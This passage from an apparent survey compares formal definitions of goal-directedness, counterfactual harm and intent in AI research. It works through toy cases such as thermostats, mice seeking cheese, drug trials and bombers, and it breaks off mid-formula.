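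None of these definitions requires looking inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) contrast them with definitions that require a certain internal structure. They cite Hubinger et al. (2019) for the idea of a "goal-slot", a part of the system that holds the goal it optimises for. On this structural view, a goal-directed system contains an explicit goal, or a process that searches possible actions for ones that would achieve it. Other researchers they cite want the goal to be a concept in the system's model of the world, or look for human-like traits such as planning and self-awareness.

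A program that plans a route through a maze and one that has memorised the same route make the same turns. Watching them in that maze can't distinguish them, but only the planner contains a search. AlphaGo's network is a more realistic example. Orseau and colleagues would treat it as an agent even when it doesn't look ahead. On the structural view, it might count as an agent only when combined with the tree search that AlphaGo normally runs on top of it.

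This view is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody can identify a goal or a search just by looking at a network's weights. Xu and Rivera note that Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, has doubts about finding either one, and that even the more basic notion of a "feature" has only a preliminary definition. They also cite evidence that one common type of network behaves like a collection of short, fairly independent paths, which would leave little room for a long search. That evidence seems less relevant to a language model that writes out a plan before it acts, since it can carry out the search in the text it writes.

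MacDermott and colleagues see advantages in examining a network's internals. Someone who had worked out the network's algorithm might be able to tell which variables it aims at, and the answer could remain correct in new conditions. But they think the methods for doing this are still too immature, and that measuring behaviour is more practical for now. Xu and Rivera's own definition, which depends on how likely a policy is to result from optimising a reward function, doesn't depend on internal structure either.

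### The same cases under each definition

A dagger in the table marks a verdict that none of the papers states, but which follows from applying the definition to the case.

| Case | Probability of being an agent | Adaptation | MEG | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About 0.5 | Not alone, but yes together with its designers | Maximal, if the goal is the right temperature† | Holds a target but does no search† |
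| Trained policy with frozen weights | High for AlphaGo's network | Usually not alone, but yes together with its training | High, if it usually makes good choices† | Depends on what is inside† |
| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | 0.50 or 0.98, depending on the candidate goals† | Not an agent | Zero or maximal, depending on how many sizes are possible† | No goal and no search† |
| Mouse that always runs away from the cheese | Same as for one that always finds it† | Agent, if it keeps avoiding the cheese wherever it is† | Maximal | Depends on what is inside† |
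| Mouse that always finds the cheese, with mechanism variables | Same in both models† | Agent | Maximal | Same in both models† |
| The same mouse, without mechanism variables | Same in both models† | Not an agent | Maximal | Same in both models† |

MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the rock, but their formula gives it a score once somebody decides what sizes it could have had. Treat the rock's size as its decision, and let the utility be 1 if the water stops and 0 otherwise. If the rock could only have had the size it has, there is one option, and a random guess predicts it perfectly:

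$$\text{MEG} = \log 1 - \log \tfrac{1}{1} = 0$$

Now suppose that the modeller allows 100 sizes and that only one of them blocks the pipe. The rock always "chooses" that size, so the goal of stopping the water predicts it perfectly, while a random guess is right one time in a hundred:

$$\text{MEG} = \log 1 - \log \tfrac{1}{100} = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$$

This is the maximum for 100 options and more than six times the perfect mouse's score. If ten of the sizes would have blocked the pipe, the goal narrows the choice only to those ten, and the score is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The modeller could instead use the variable to represent whichever rock rolls into the pipe next. If the stream carries all 100 sizes equally often, that variable is uniformly random and MEG is zero again, even if the next rock happens to fit.

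The agent-or-device probability has a similar problem. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give the rock a 0.98 probability of being an agent if we keep the same 100 sizes, use a single observation, and make stopping the water the only candidate goal. If the candidates instead include a separate goal for each size ("be 7 centimetres wide", "be 8 centimetres wide"), the probability falls to 0.50, because some goal would have fitted a rock of any size. Kenton and colleagues are right that an accident can count as purposeful under this definition, but whether it does depends on the choice of candidate goals.

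### Disagreements that come from free parameters

The rock's scores differ because the definitions leave some choices to the user, and such choices also explain much of the rest of the table. The adaptation verdicts on the thermostat and the frozen policy depend on where the user draws the system's boundary. The choice of variables matters too. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which may or may not give correct readings. If the model includes all of this, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the model omits the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer itself as the decision. They find both answers reasonable, since somebody did decide to make the thermometer that way.

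Orseau and colleagues' definition depends heavily on the prior, the weights given to candidate devices and agents before the observer has seen anything. One natural prior gives more weight to devices that a shorter computer program can describe. But a short program can contain a planner, so a device explanation is never much longer than an agent explanation, even for a network that plays Go. If the prior also penalises devices for heavy use of computing time, everything may start to look like an agent, because the definition doesn't count the computing time agents use to plan. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated utility functions. They acknowledge that the result depends on the prior and call it a subjective probability. A borderline verdict may therefore reflect the observer's choice of prior more than the system.

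MacDermott and colleagues use the mouse to make a related criticism of the adaptation definition. A modeller can treat the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees, or as a mechanism variable that determines which movement leads to the cheese. They point out that the two models have essentially the same causal structure, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables, and the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. MEG uses ordinary causal models, so it gives the mouse the same score in both cases.

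Kenton and colleagues suggest that a change to a mechanism lasts across many repetitions of the same situation, so the system can learn about it. This works well for a mouse that someone puts back on the ice every morning, but it is less clear for a language model whose weights are frozen. Suppose an engineer swaps the functions of two buttons that the model operates, mentions this in the prompt, and the model presses the other button. If the prompt is an ordinary observation, the model's policy hasn't changed, because it already covered what to do after reading such a prompt. If the prompt is how the model learns about a changed mechanism, the model has adapted and is an agent despite its frozen weights. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell them about such changes in ordinary language, and it's not obvious why the same shouldn't count for the model.

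MacDermott and colleagues also object that the adaptation definition gives a yes-or-no answer, while Dennett's view suggests that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The definition requires the goal to be a variable in the model, while they treat a goal as a hypothesis that the observer adds. They also consider the procedure too theoretical to apply in practice. A graded version of the adaptation test could remove the first objection, so we learn little from it about what a goal is.

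### Disagreements about what a goal is

Definitions of goal-directedness can disagree even when they are applied to the same system, actions and goal. Suppose that the thermostat is only the box on the wall, that it can switch the heater on or off, and that the goal is the right temperature. It always makes the better choice, so its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for two options, but it still isn't an agent under the adaptation definition. This is because MEG measures how well the goal predicts what the thermostat does, while the adaptation definition depends on what it would do if its actions stopped serving the goal.

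Once someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat makes the worst choice every time, but its MEG is still 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result because they are measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistent success. They note that MEG could instead be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The rewired thermostat would then score −0.69. When there are two options, Orseau and colleagues' formula also treats always choosing the worse one the same as always choosing the better one, because it weights every error rate from 0 to 100% equally.

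Kenton and colleagues' definition separates two kinds of policy that reliably do the worst thing, though they don't discuss such policies. A mouse that always runs to the side without the cheese would adapt if the cheese moved, so it is an agent that wants to avoid cheese. A mouse that always runs left, in a cage where the cheese is always on the right, also does the worst thing every time. But it would keep running left if the cheese moved, so it isn't an agent. Both mice have the same MEG, 0.69.

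People who disagree about whether the mouse that avoids cheese is goal-directed probably disagree only about what the term means. One may mean "directed toward getting the cheese" and another "directed toward some outcome that involves the cheese", and they could agree on everything else. The disagreement about the mouse that always runs left is harder to dismiss as verbal. Two people could agree about everything it has done, and even about what it would do in another cage, and still disagree about whether it has been pursuing a goal.

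The difference is more serious for the recommender from the bank story. Suppose it shows everyone the false headline. This is the uniquely best choice whether its goal is to get clicks, to make users hold false beliefs, or to make them lose money, so its MEG is 0.69 for all three goals. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, it is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate variable as toward the target. In the recommender's case, the false belief scores at least as high as the click.

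The adaptation test can separate these goals if the training process counts as part of the system. If the bank stopped charging a penalty for early withdrawal, users would no longer lose money, but retraining would still produce a recommender that showed the false headline. If users stopped clicking on alarming stories, retraining would produce a different recommender. By this test, clicks are the goal, the false belief is a means, and the loss is a side effect. A regulator who relied on MEG alone could accuse the company of running a system that tries to ruin its users.

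MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG can't distinguish a true goal from an outcome that happened to accompany it, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under the conditions tested. MEG can also give two almost identical policies very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them into different parts of their environment. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and the same objection applies to MEG.

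### A repair that brings two definitions closer

MacDermott and colleagues consider MEG's most important drawback to be that a score may not carry over to new conditions. They suggest also measuring MEG under interventions, but leave this for future work. A rough version of that measurement is easy to try on the cases above.

If the pipe has 100 equally likely widths, each requiring a different size of rock, the rock fits only one of them. It does no better than a random choice of size, so its MEG drops from 4.6 to zero. If half of the heaters work in reverse, and the model allows the thermostat's decision to depend on which kind it has, the thermostat ignores the difference and is right half the time, so its MEG is also zero. The mouse that always finds the cheese and the mouse that always avoids it both keep their MEG of 0.69, because they already adjust to where the cheese is. With these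 changes, MEG is positive in the four cases exactly when the system would adapt.

The repair adds a free parameter, because somebody has to choose the interventions and how often each one occurs. If only one heater in ten runs backwards, the thermostat is right 90% of the time and scores about 0.37. Adaptation then becomes a matter of degree, which depends on how unusual the conditions are that the modeller is willing to include. For a safety test, engineers can at least discuss this choice, since they usually have some idea of the conditions their system might face.

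If the repair works beyond these toy cases, that would be some evidence that MEG and the adaptation definition are two attempts at one unfinished concept, though weaker than if the same people hadn't worked on both. The repair doesn't bring the structural view any closer to them. Engineers could retrain a memorised list of responses after every change to its environment, and the list together with its training would pass the adaptation test without containing a search. The lack of a search may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the system, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to find the goal inside the network and change it, which suggests that the structural view is about a different concept.

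## Test cases for harm

Philosophers most often define harm using the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Researchers have recently formalized this account, added conditions to it, and argued for replacing it with a comparison of averages. Their definitions differ on cases involving theft and medicine, and even on whether two drugs with the same survival rate are equally harmful.

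### Three definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparative account into a number. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in context $x$, and the outcome is $y$. The formula compares this with a default action $\bar a$, which whoever applies the definition has to choose:

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

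Here $U$ is the affected person's utility function, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome she would have had under the default. The formula conditions on what actually happened to her, because that is evidence about what sort of person she is and so about how she would have fared under the default. It then averages her losses, counting any gain as zero.

Benefit is defined by a mirror-image formula. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore cause any amount of extra harm if the extra benefit is slightly larger. They subtract $\lambda h$ from the agent's utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it avoids harm.

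Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a yes-or-no definition that requires an actual cause. Instead of a default action, it uses a default utility $d$, a level of welfare against which to judge the outcome. An action $x$ that led to outcome $o$ harmed someone if:

- her utility in $o$ is below $d$;
- there are an alternative action $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

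"Caused" is used in Halpern's 2015 sense, which allows one to hold other variables at their actual values while changing the action. The harm is strict if, with no other variables held fixed, $x'$ would have left her no worse off than $x$ did.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend an interventionist definition from earlier work in medical statistics. A new treatment $a_2$ is harmful relative to the standard of care $a_1$ if

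$$\mathbb{E}[\mu(Y^{a_2})]-\mathbb{E}[\mu(Y^{a_1})]<0$$

where $\mu$ is a utility function and $Y^{a}$ is the outcome under treatment $a$. This compares the average results of two groups. It never asks what would have happened to a particular patient, so an ordinary randomised trial can answer it.

### Equal survival, unequal harm

Richens and colleagues' main example is a choice between two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues observe that doctors prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

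The causal model gives each patient three independent traits. Half of patients are robust and recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 must be both resistant and not robust, and so would have died untreated. Treatment 1's expected harm is therefore zero. Treatment 2 kills patients who are robust but allergic, so its expected harm is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. It also saves more people who would otherwise have died, so its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 for both treatments.

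The interventionist definition uses only that net gain, so it finds neither treatment harmful and no difference between them.

Under the actual-cause definition, how much harm a treatment does depends on what else the doctor could have done. Suppose the default utility is that of surviving. If the only alternative is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, as in the comparative formula. But if the doctor could have given either treatment, 80% of the 20% who died after treatment 1 would have survived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 also harms 16% by the same calculation, so the definition no longer distinguishes the two. Richens and colleagues object that when one drug fails a patient whom another would have saved, doctors call the first drug less effective for her, not harmful.

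Penalising harm also differs from penalising risk. In another example, Alice has an investment with an expected return of 100 dollars and a standard deviation of 100 dollars. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return 80 dollars, or make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It scales the investment, or cancels it if the penalty is high enough, because it counts the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, so the penalty must be fairly large to protect her.

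Richens and colleagues applied their formula to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, and found a dose with 90% less expected harm than the most effective dose but only 2% less effect on symptoms.

### A theorem about objectives without counterfactuals

Most machine learning systems maximise the average of some score $J(a,x,y)$, which depends on the action, the context and the outcome, but not on what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues call this a factual objective. Examples include expected utility and a reward based on human feedback about outcomes.

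"Counterfactual Harm" proves that for any factual objective (one that depends only on what actually happens), the way outcomes arise could change so that maximising the objective becomes "strictly harmful". That is, the agent may choose an action even though another would give the user at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Retraining the agent on data from the new environment doesn't help.

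The theorem assumes that no hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that the user cares enough about outcomes that, for the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of any one of them is better for her than the worst outcome of any other.

A simplified version of the proof uses two hospitals, each choosing between drug A and drug B. Both drugs have a survival rate of 80%, and half of patients would survive untreated. In the first hospital, everyone who dies after taking drug A would have died untreated, while some of the patients killed by drug B would have lived. In the second hospital, the drugs' roles are reversed. The records of who took which drug and who survived look the same in both hospitals, so a factual objective gives each drug the same score in both. Favouring drug A therefore causes needless harm in the second hospital, favouring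 drug B causes it in the first, and indifference allows it in both.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a factual objective can look safe in training and is "guaranteed" to become harmful after certain changes. The theorem shows that such changes exist, but not how likely they are. The proof also compares the non-default actions directly, as if the agent had to choose between them. The result would not apply to an objective that rewarded only the default action, because the formula always counts that action as harmless, although such an agent would be useless.

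Someone who accepts the interventionist definition has little reason to worry about the theorem, because under that definition an agent that maximises the user's expected utility never harms her relative to any default it could have chosen. The two sides define harm differently, and that is the only reason they disagree about whether the most common kind of objective can be safe.

### Thefts, gifts and rescues

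The table applies the definitions to some standard cases. A dagger marks a verdict that follows from the definition but does not appear in any of the papers. The verdicts under the interventionist definition are for an imagined large group of people in the same situation.

| Case | Comparative formula | Actual cause and default utility | Interventionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob, whom Eve would otherwise have robbed of the same things | Total harm 0, direct harm 1 | Harm† | No harm† |
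| Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing 2 | Total harm 0, direct harm 1 | Harm, but not strict harm† | No harm† |
| Alice steals from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and pays it all back | Total harm 0†, direct harm equal to the theft | No harm, if the default is what Bob had at first | No harm† |
| Alice thinks about giving Bob her golf clubs, then keeps them | 0, if keeping them is the default | No harm, if the default is having no clubs | No harm, if keeping them is the baseline† |
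| A doctor withholds the standard treatment, and the patient dies | 0.6, if the default is treatment 1† | Harm, if treatment would have saved him† | Harm† |
| An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom enemies would have shot either way | 0 | Harm | No harm† |

If Eve was about to rob Bob anyway, a plain comparison implies that Alice did him no harm, which few people would accept. Philosophers call this preemption. The actual-cause definition avoids this result by holding fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob him. Without Alice's theft, Bob would then keep his clubs, so the theft caused his loss. Beckers and colleagues treat another case the same way. Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. They count the heart attack as harmful because the cannonball didn't kill him.

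Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by measuring harm along only some of the paths in the causal model. They ignore the path from Alice's action through Eve's and count only the direct harm. The recommender that shows a user a false headline when a rival platform would have shown it too is in Alice's position. Its total harm to the user is zero, but its direct harm is the user's entire loss.

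But direct harm isn't always the right measure. Suppose Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice can't stop her, but she can shoot Bob first and give him a painless death. Richens and colleagues point out that this case has the same causal model as one in which Alice steals a dollar from Bob and so prevents the theft of two. Many people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing the dollar but not by shooting him. A definition that uses only the causal model and the utilities must treat the two cases alike. Under the actual-cause definition, both are harm, but not strict harm.

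Richens and colleagues conclude that direct and total harm are different kinds of harm, and that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no answer until we say which we mean. This would make harm a cluster of concepts. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get whatever result she wants, and they ask for a principle for choosing them. Richens and colleagues reply that statisticians who measure the effects of treatments choose paths all the time. But a statistician usually chooses paths to fit the question she was asked, whereas we ask the same question about both stories of Alice and react to them differently. The stories seem to differ mainly in why Alice acted, since she shot Bob for his sake and robbed him for her own, and the equations don't include her reasons.

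The verdict also depends on which actions we count as available. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. He would have been injured much more if the car had done nothing. If its only options were to swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob says it should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. The manufacturer assumes drivers need ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away. If we add "alert Bob" to the options and believe he could have steered around the obstacle, the car strictly harmed him.

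### Failing to help

A plain comparison has the opposite problem with the golf clubs. Bob would have been better off if Alice had given them to him, so keeping them would count as harming him. This seems wrong, because she only failed to benefit him. Both groups avoid this verdict by choosing a suitable default, but under a different default the same act can count as harm. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, Richens and colleagues make handing over the clubs the default, so she harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues think that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

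The harm done by an omission also depends on the default. Suppose that clinical guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies. The patient must not have been robust, so treatment 1 would have saved him only if he wasn't resistant to it, which has a probability of 0.6. If treatment 1 is the default, the harm is therefore 0.6. For a passing stranger who could have treated the same patient but had no duty to, Richens and colleagues make doing nothing the default, so the harm is zero.

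Default utilities don't always allow this flexibility. In Richens and colleagues' extension of the golf story, Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's welfare after it. But then Alice harmed him too, because he would have been safe if she had given him a club. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to depend on the context, but here the context is the same for both women. To count only Eve's action as harm, the default would have to depend on whose action we are judging.

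The drowning soldier is another of Richens and colleagues' counterexamples. One enemy marksman will shoot the soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second marksman kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first marksman never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so under the actual-cause definition, the officer harmed him. The same reasoning gave the right answer about Batman, where the cannonball also played no part in the death. It isn't obvious how to repair the definition so that it blocks this reasoning for the officer but keeps it for Batman.

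### How much rests on the default

Richens and colleagues' model of the two treatments shows how much the choice of default can change. These are the expected harms that their formula gives when each option serves as the default:

| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

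If the default is no treatment, treatment 2 does harm and treatment 1 doesn't, which is the verdict that made the example persuasive. If the default is instead the standard of care, the verdict depends on what that standard is. In a hospital whose guidelines prescribe treatment 2, treatment 1 is the harmful one, even though it has never killed anybody.

Beckers and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than his illness, the doctor has clearly harmed him, but the formula gives zero harm if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the morally preferred action. To decide whether a drug harmed a patient, we normally compare taking it with not taking it, whereas to decide whether a doctor was negligent, we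 compare what the doctor did with the guidelines. Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a third consideration, which action is better on average. They judge that action against the worse one as a baseline, and ask which individuals would have done better under the baseline. This suits their purpose, because a learning algorithm that maximises averages will tend to choose the better action regardless of the people who do worse under it.

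In one example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. At each stage, surgery has the higher total but leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Giving surgery at both stages produces a total outcome of 30 and an average harm rate of 1/2. Switching everyone to medication at the second stage lowers the total only to 29 and halves the harm rate to 1/4. At least one patient would have done better with surgery at that stage, since surgery had the higher total, but her loss doesn't count as harm because the definition applies only to surgery. The definition also can't be used to compare treatments 1 and 2, which have the same average.

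Elsewhere, Li and colleagues rank actions by severity or cost. Their algorithm lets the user choose a reference action or take one from an existing policy, so the baseline changes with the task even within one paper.

These choices explain much of the disagreement between the comparative formula and the actual-cause definition. Richens and colleagues show that, with one action and one outcome, their own formula gives strict harm if one takes the worst result over every possible default and then ignores anyone whose utility is above $d$. This agreement would be more impressive if the two groups had worked separately, but Beckers and colleagues say that a talk by Richens, which one of them attended, motivated them to look carefully at harm. The two definitions also still disagree about the soldier after everyone has chosen a default.

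### Tuberculosis treatments that run in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud argue that counterfactual harm gives bad advice when there are more than two treatments. They invent a trial of strong antibiotics against no treatment for patients with latent tuberculosis, and a second trial of weak antibiotics against strong ones. Everyone agrees on how to rank the possible outcomes, from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure:

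| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. The drug cures half of patients, all of whom do better with it. The other half do better only if they would have died without it, which is true of at most 1/6 of all patients.

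Weak antibiotics beat strong ones by the same margin. Everyone who would have developed extensively resistant tuberculosis does better on the weak drug, and so may up to 1/6 of patients who would have recovered with side effects. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off. A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would act on both trials and end up with a treatment that is worse for most of her patients than no treatment.

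This happens partly because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The rule works like a majority vote among the patients, and majority votes can also produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Richens and colleagues' formula doesn't have this problem, although Sawant and Stensrud cite it as an example of the approach they criticise. The formula weighs each loss by its size, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility. A doctor who switches treatments only when expected benefit exceeds expected harm therefore raises expected utility with every switch, so she can never return to an earlier treatment. Giving extra weight to harm makes her switch less often but doesn't make her go in circles. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three treatments have an expected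 utility of 3.5. Expected benefit and expected harm are then equal in every comparison, so a harm-averse doctor would leave each patient on his current treatment.

The baseline also changes, from no treatment in the first trial to strong antibiotics in the second. If we keep the same baseline, even counting patients produces a consistent ranking, but the option that ranks first depends on the baseline. Strong antibiotics rank first when the baseline is no treatment, weak antibiotics rank first when it is strong antibiotics, and no treatment ranks first when it is weak antibiotics.

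So the circle mostly shows that the measure is being misused to rank drugs. The number of people who would lose by switching from one drug to another is well defined for each pair, but there was never a reason to expect these comparisons to give a consistent ranking. The circle would be evidence that harm is a confused concept if people accepted both that "less harmful than" must give a consistent order and that it means "harms fewer people than it helps". Most people probably accept only the first. The circle is still a practical danger, because medicine tends to test each new drug against the current standard of care.

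The interventionist definition always gives a consistent ranking of the options once someone chooses a utility function. Sawant and Stensrud show that this choice can determine the ranking. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics come first with an expected utility of 6, followed by weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Both utility functions respect the agreed ranking of outcomes, and other functions that respect it can produce any other order of the three options.

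### Whether trial data can show who was harmed

No patient can both take a drug and not take it. A randomised trial therefore shows how many people survive with the drug and how many survive without it, but not how many of those who died with it would have lived without it. For both treatment 1 and treatment 2, the survival counts are consistent with any share of patients harmed from 0 to 20%. The numbers 0 and 0.1 come from the causal model, which assumes that patients have certain traits and that these traits are independent.

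Statisticians disagree about what to conclude from this. According to Sawant and Stensrud, one side, which includes Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, holds that treatment decisions don't need individual counterfactuals. Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller, on the other side, argue that some notions of harm cannot be expressed without them. Sawant and Stensrud, who side with Dawid and Senn, note that researchers who want narrower bounds usually assume something about how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related, such as that people who do well with one treatment tend to do well with the other. Such an assumption is often plausible, but no experiment can test it. Data about patients' characteristics can also narrow the bounds when the outcome is simply life or death, though Sawant and Stensrud expect less improvement for outcomes with many possible values.

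To estimate harm, Li and colleagues have to assume how strongly each patient's outcomes under different drugs are correlated. They tried their method on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients and varied this correlation. At one setting of the penalty for harm, the learned policy's estimated harm rate was 0.081 with a correlation of 0 and 0.113 with a correlation of 1. They recommend reporting results for a range of correlations, since the true one can't be determined from the data.

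Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a good causal model. Without one, they suggest using the highest level of harm that the data allow, which guarantees that the agent is at least as cautious as intended. But this upper limit is 20% for both treatments, so a cautious agent would have no reason to prefer treatment 1, even though the example was meant to show why it should.

There may be a fact about who was harmed even when we lack the data to identify them. A post-mortem might reveal that an allergic reaction killed the patient, which the trial's survival counts leave out, and a doctor who knew enough about the disease might be able to say whether the patient would have recovered on his own. But because the data are lacking, a regulator who adopts a counterfactual definition also needs to say what evidence would settle a case.

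### Doing away with harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks the search for a definition of harm has failed. In a 2012 paper that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes replacing it with better-behaved notions. He considers preemption and failure to benefit the most serious problems for the comparative account.

Defenders of the comparative account, such as Justin Klocksiem, think it can handle cases like these. Richens and colleagues defend it by arguing that the puzzles come from causation or from an unstated baseline. On their view, "was this act harmful?" is incomplete in the same way as "was this drug effective?", because both leave out the baseline. We rarely notice because it is usually clear from context.

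Causal accounts instead define harming someone as causing her to be in a bad state. Elizabeth Harman lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death as bad states. This explains why Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, since having no golf clubs is not a bad state. Richens and colleagues point out that it has more trouble explaining why a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings harms the victim, who is still rich. They also object that these accounts don't define causation, and that the formal definitions of it rely on counterfactuals anyway.

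Beckers and colleagues use a medical example to argue for keeping a comparison with alternatives in the definition of harm. Suppose the best available surgery gives a dying patient only temporary relief. The surgery causes a state worse than being healthy, but it would be odd to say that the surgeon harmed him. Their definition avoids this conclusion by requiring that some alternative would have caused a better outcome. It is close to the philosopher Thomas Bontly's definition, with a default utility added.

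The philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg have collected cases against causal accounts. In one, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, when he would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than in the most likely alternative, but the Joker plainly harmed him. The definition from Beckers and colleagues correctly counts this as harm because it considers every alternative, including leaving Batman alone. Considering every alternative also causes the problem in the golf clubs case, so they need the default utility to fix it.

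Beckers and colleagues respond to Bradley's two problems by arguing that Halpern's definition of causation handles preemption and the default utility handles failure to benefit. They add that engineers can't drop the concept of harm, because an autonomous system has no informal understanding of it to fall back on. Their response answers the cases Bradley gave, but the soldier case and the version of the golf story with Eve suggest that new counterexamples will keep appearing.

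Richens and colleagues' position is closer to Bradley's than it looks. If every claim about harm has to name a default and say which causal paths count, more precise notions have already replaced the ordinary word, much as Bradley wanted. Those notions would resolve disagreements that arise only because people have different comparisons in mind. Beckers and colleagues' example of a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain suggests that people sometimes disagree for other reasons too. They describe the dispute over whether she harmed him as one about the right default utility. Both sides could agree that she harmed him relative to being alive but not relative to being in agony, and still disagree about which comparison she should be judged by.

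## Test cases for intent

Alice's theft of a dollar and her mercy killing of Bob have the same causal model and differ mainly in why she acted. Definitions of intent try to add her reason to the model. These definitions agree about many ordinary cases, but they disagree about side effects, attempts that are unlikely to succeed, and systems that cannot predict the effects of their actions.

### Fixing an outcome in advance

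In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose that an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. They work out what the agent would have done instead by assuming that it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Philosophers often discuss intent using two bombers who drop the same bombs on the same town. The tactical bomber wants to destroy a factory and knows that the people living next to it will die. The terror bomber wants to kill those people because their deaths will make their government surrender. Suppose that each gains 10 if he gets what he wants and that the flight costs 1:

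| | Bomb | Don't bomb | Don't bomb, but the deaths happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical bomber | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Terror bomber | 9 | 0 | 10 |

If the deaths were going to happen anyway, the tactical bomber would still fly, because the factory would still be standing. The terror bomber would not, because the deaths alone would bring the surrender he wants. So only the terror bomber intended the deaths. The tactical bomber's feelings about them don't change this. Even if remorse over the deaths lowers his utility by 4, he still prefers to bomb, whether or not they would happen anyway.

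The formal definition compares the agent's action $a$ with a reference set of alternatives, $REF(a)$. The agent intends to affect a variable by doing $a$ if the variable belongs to some set $O$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}[U(a',\, O \leftarrow O_a)]$$

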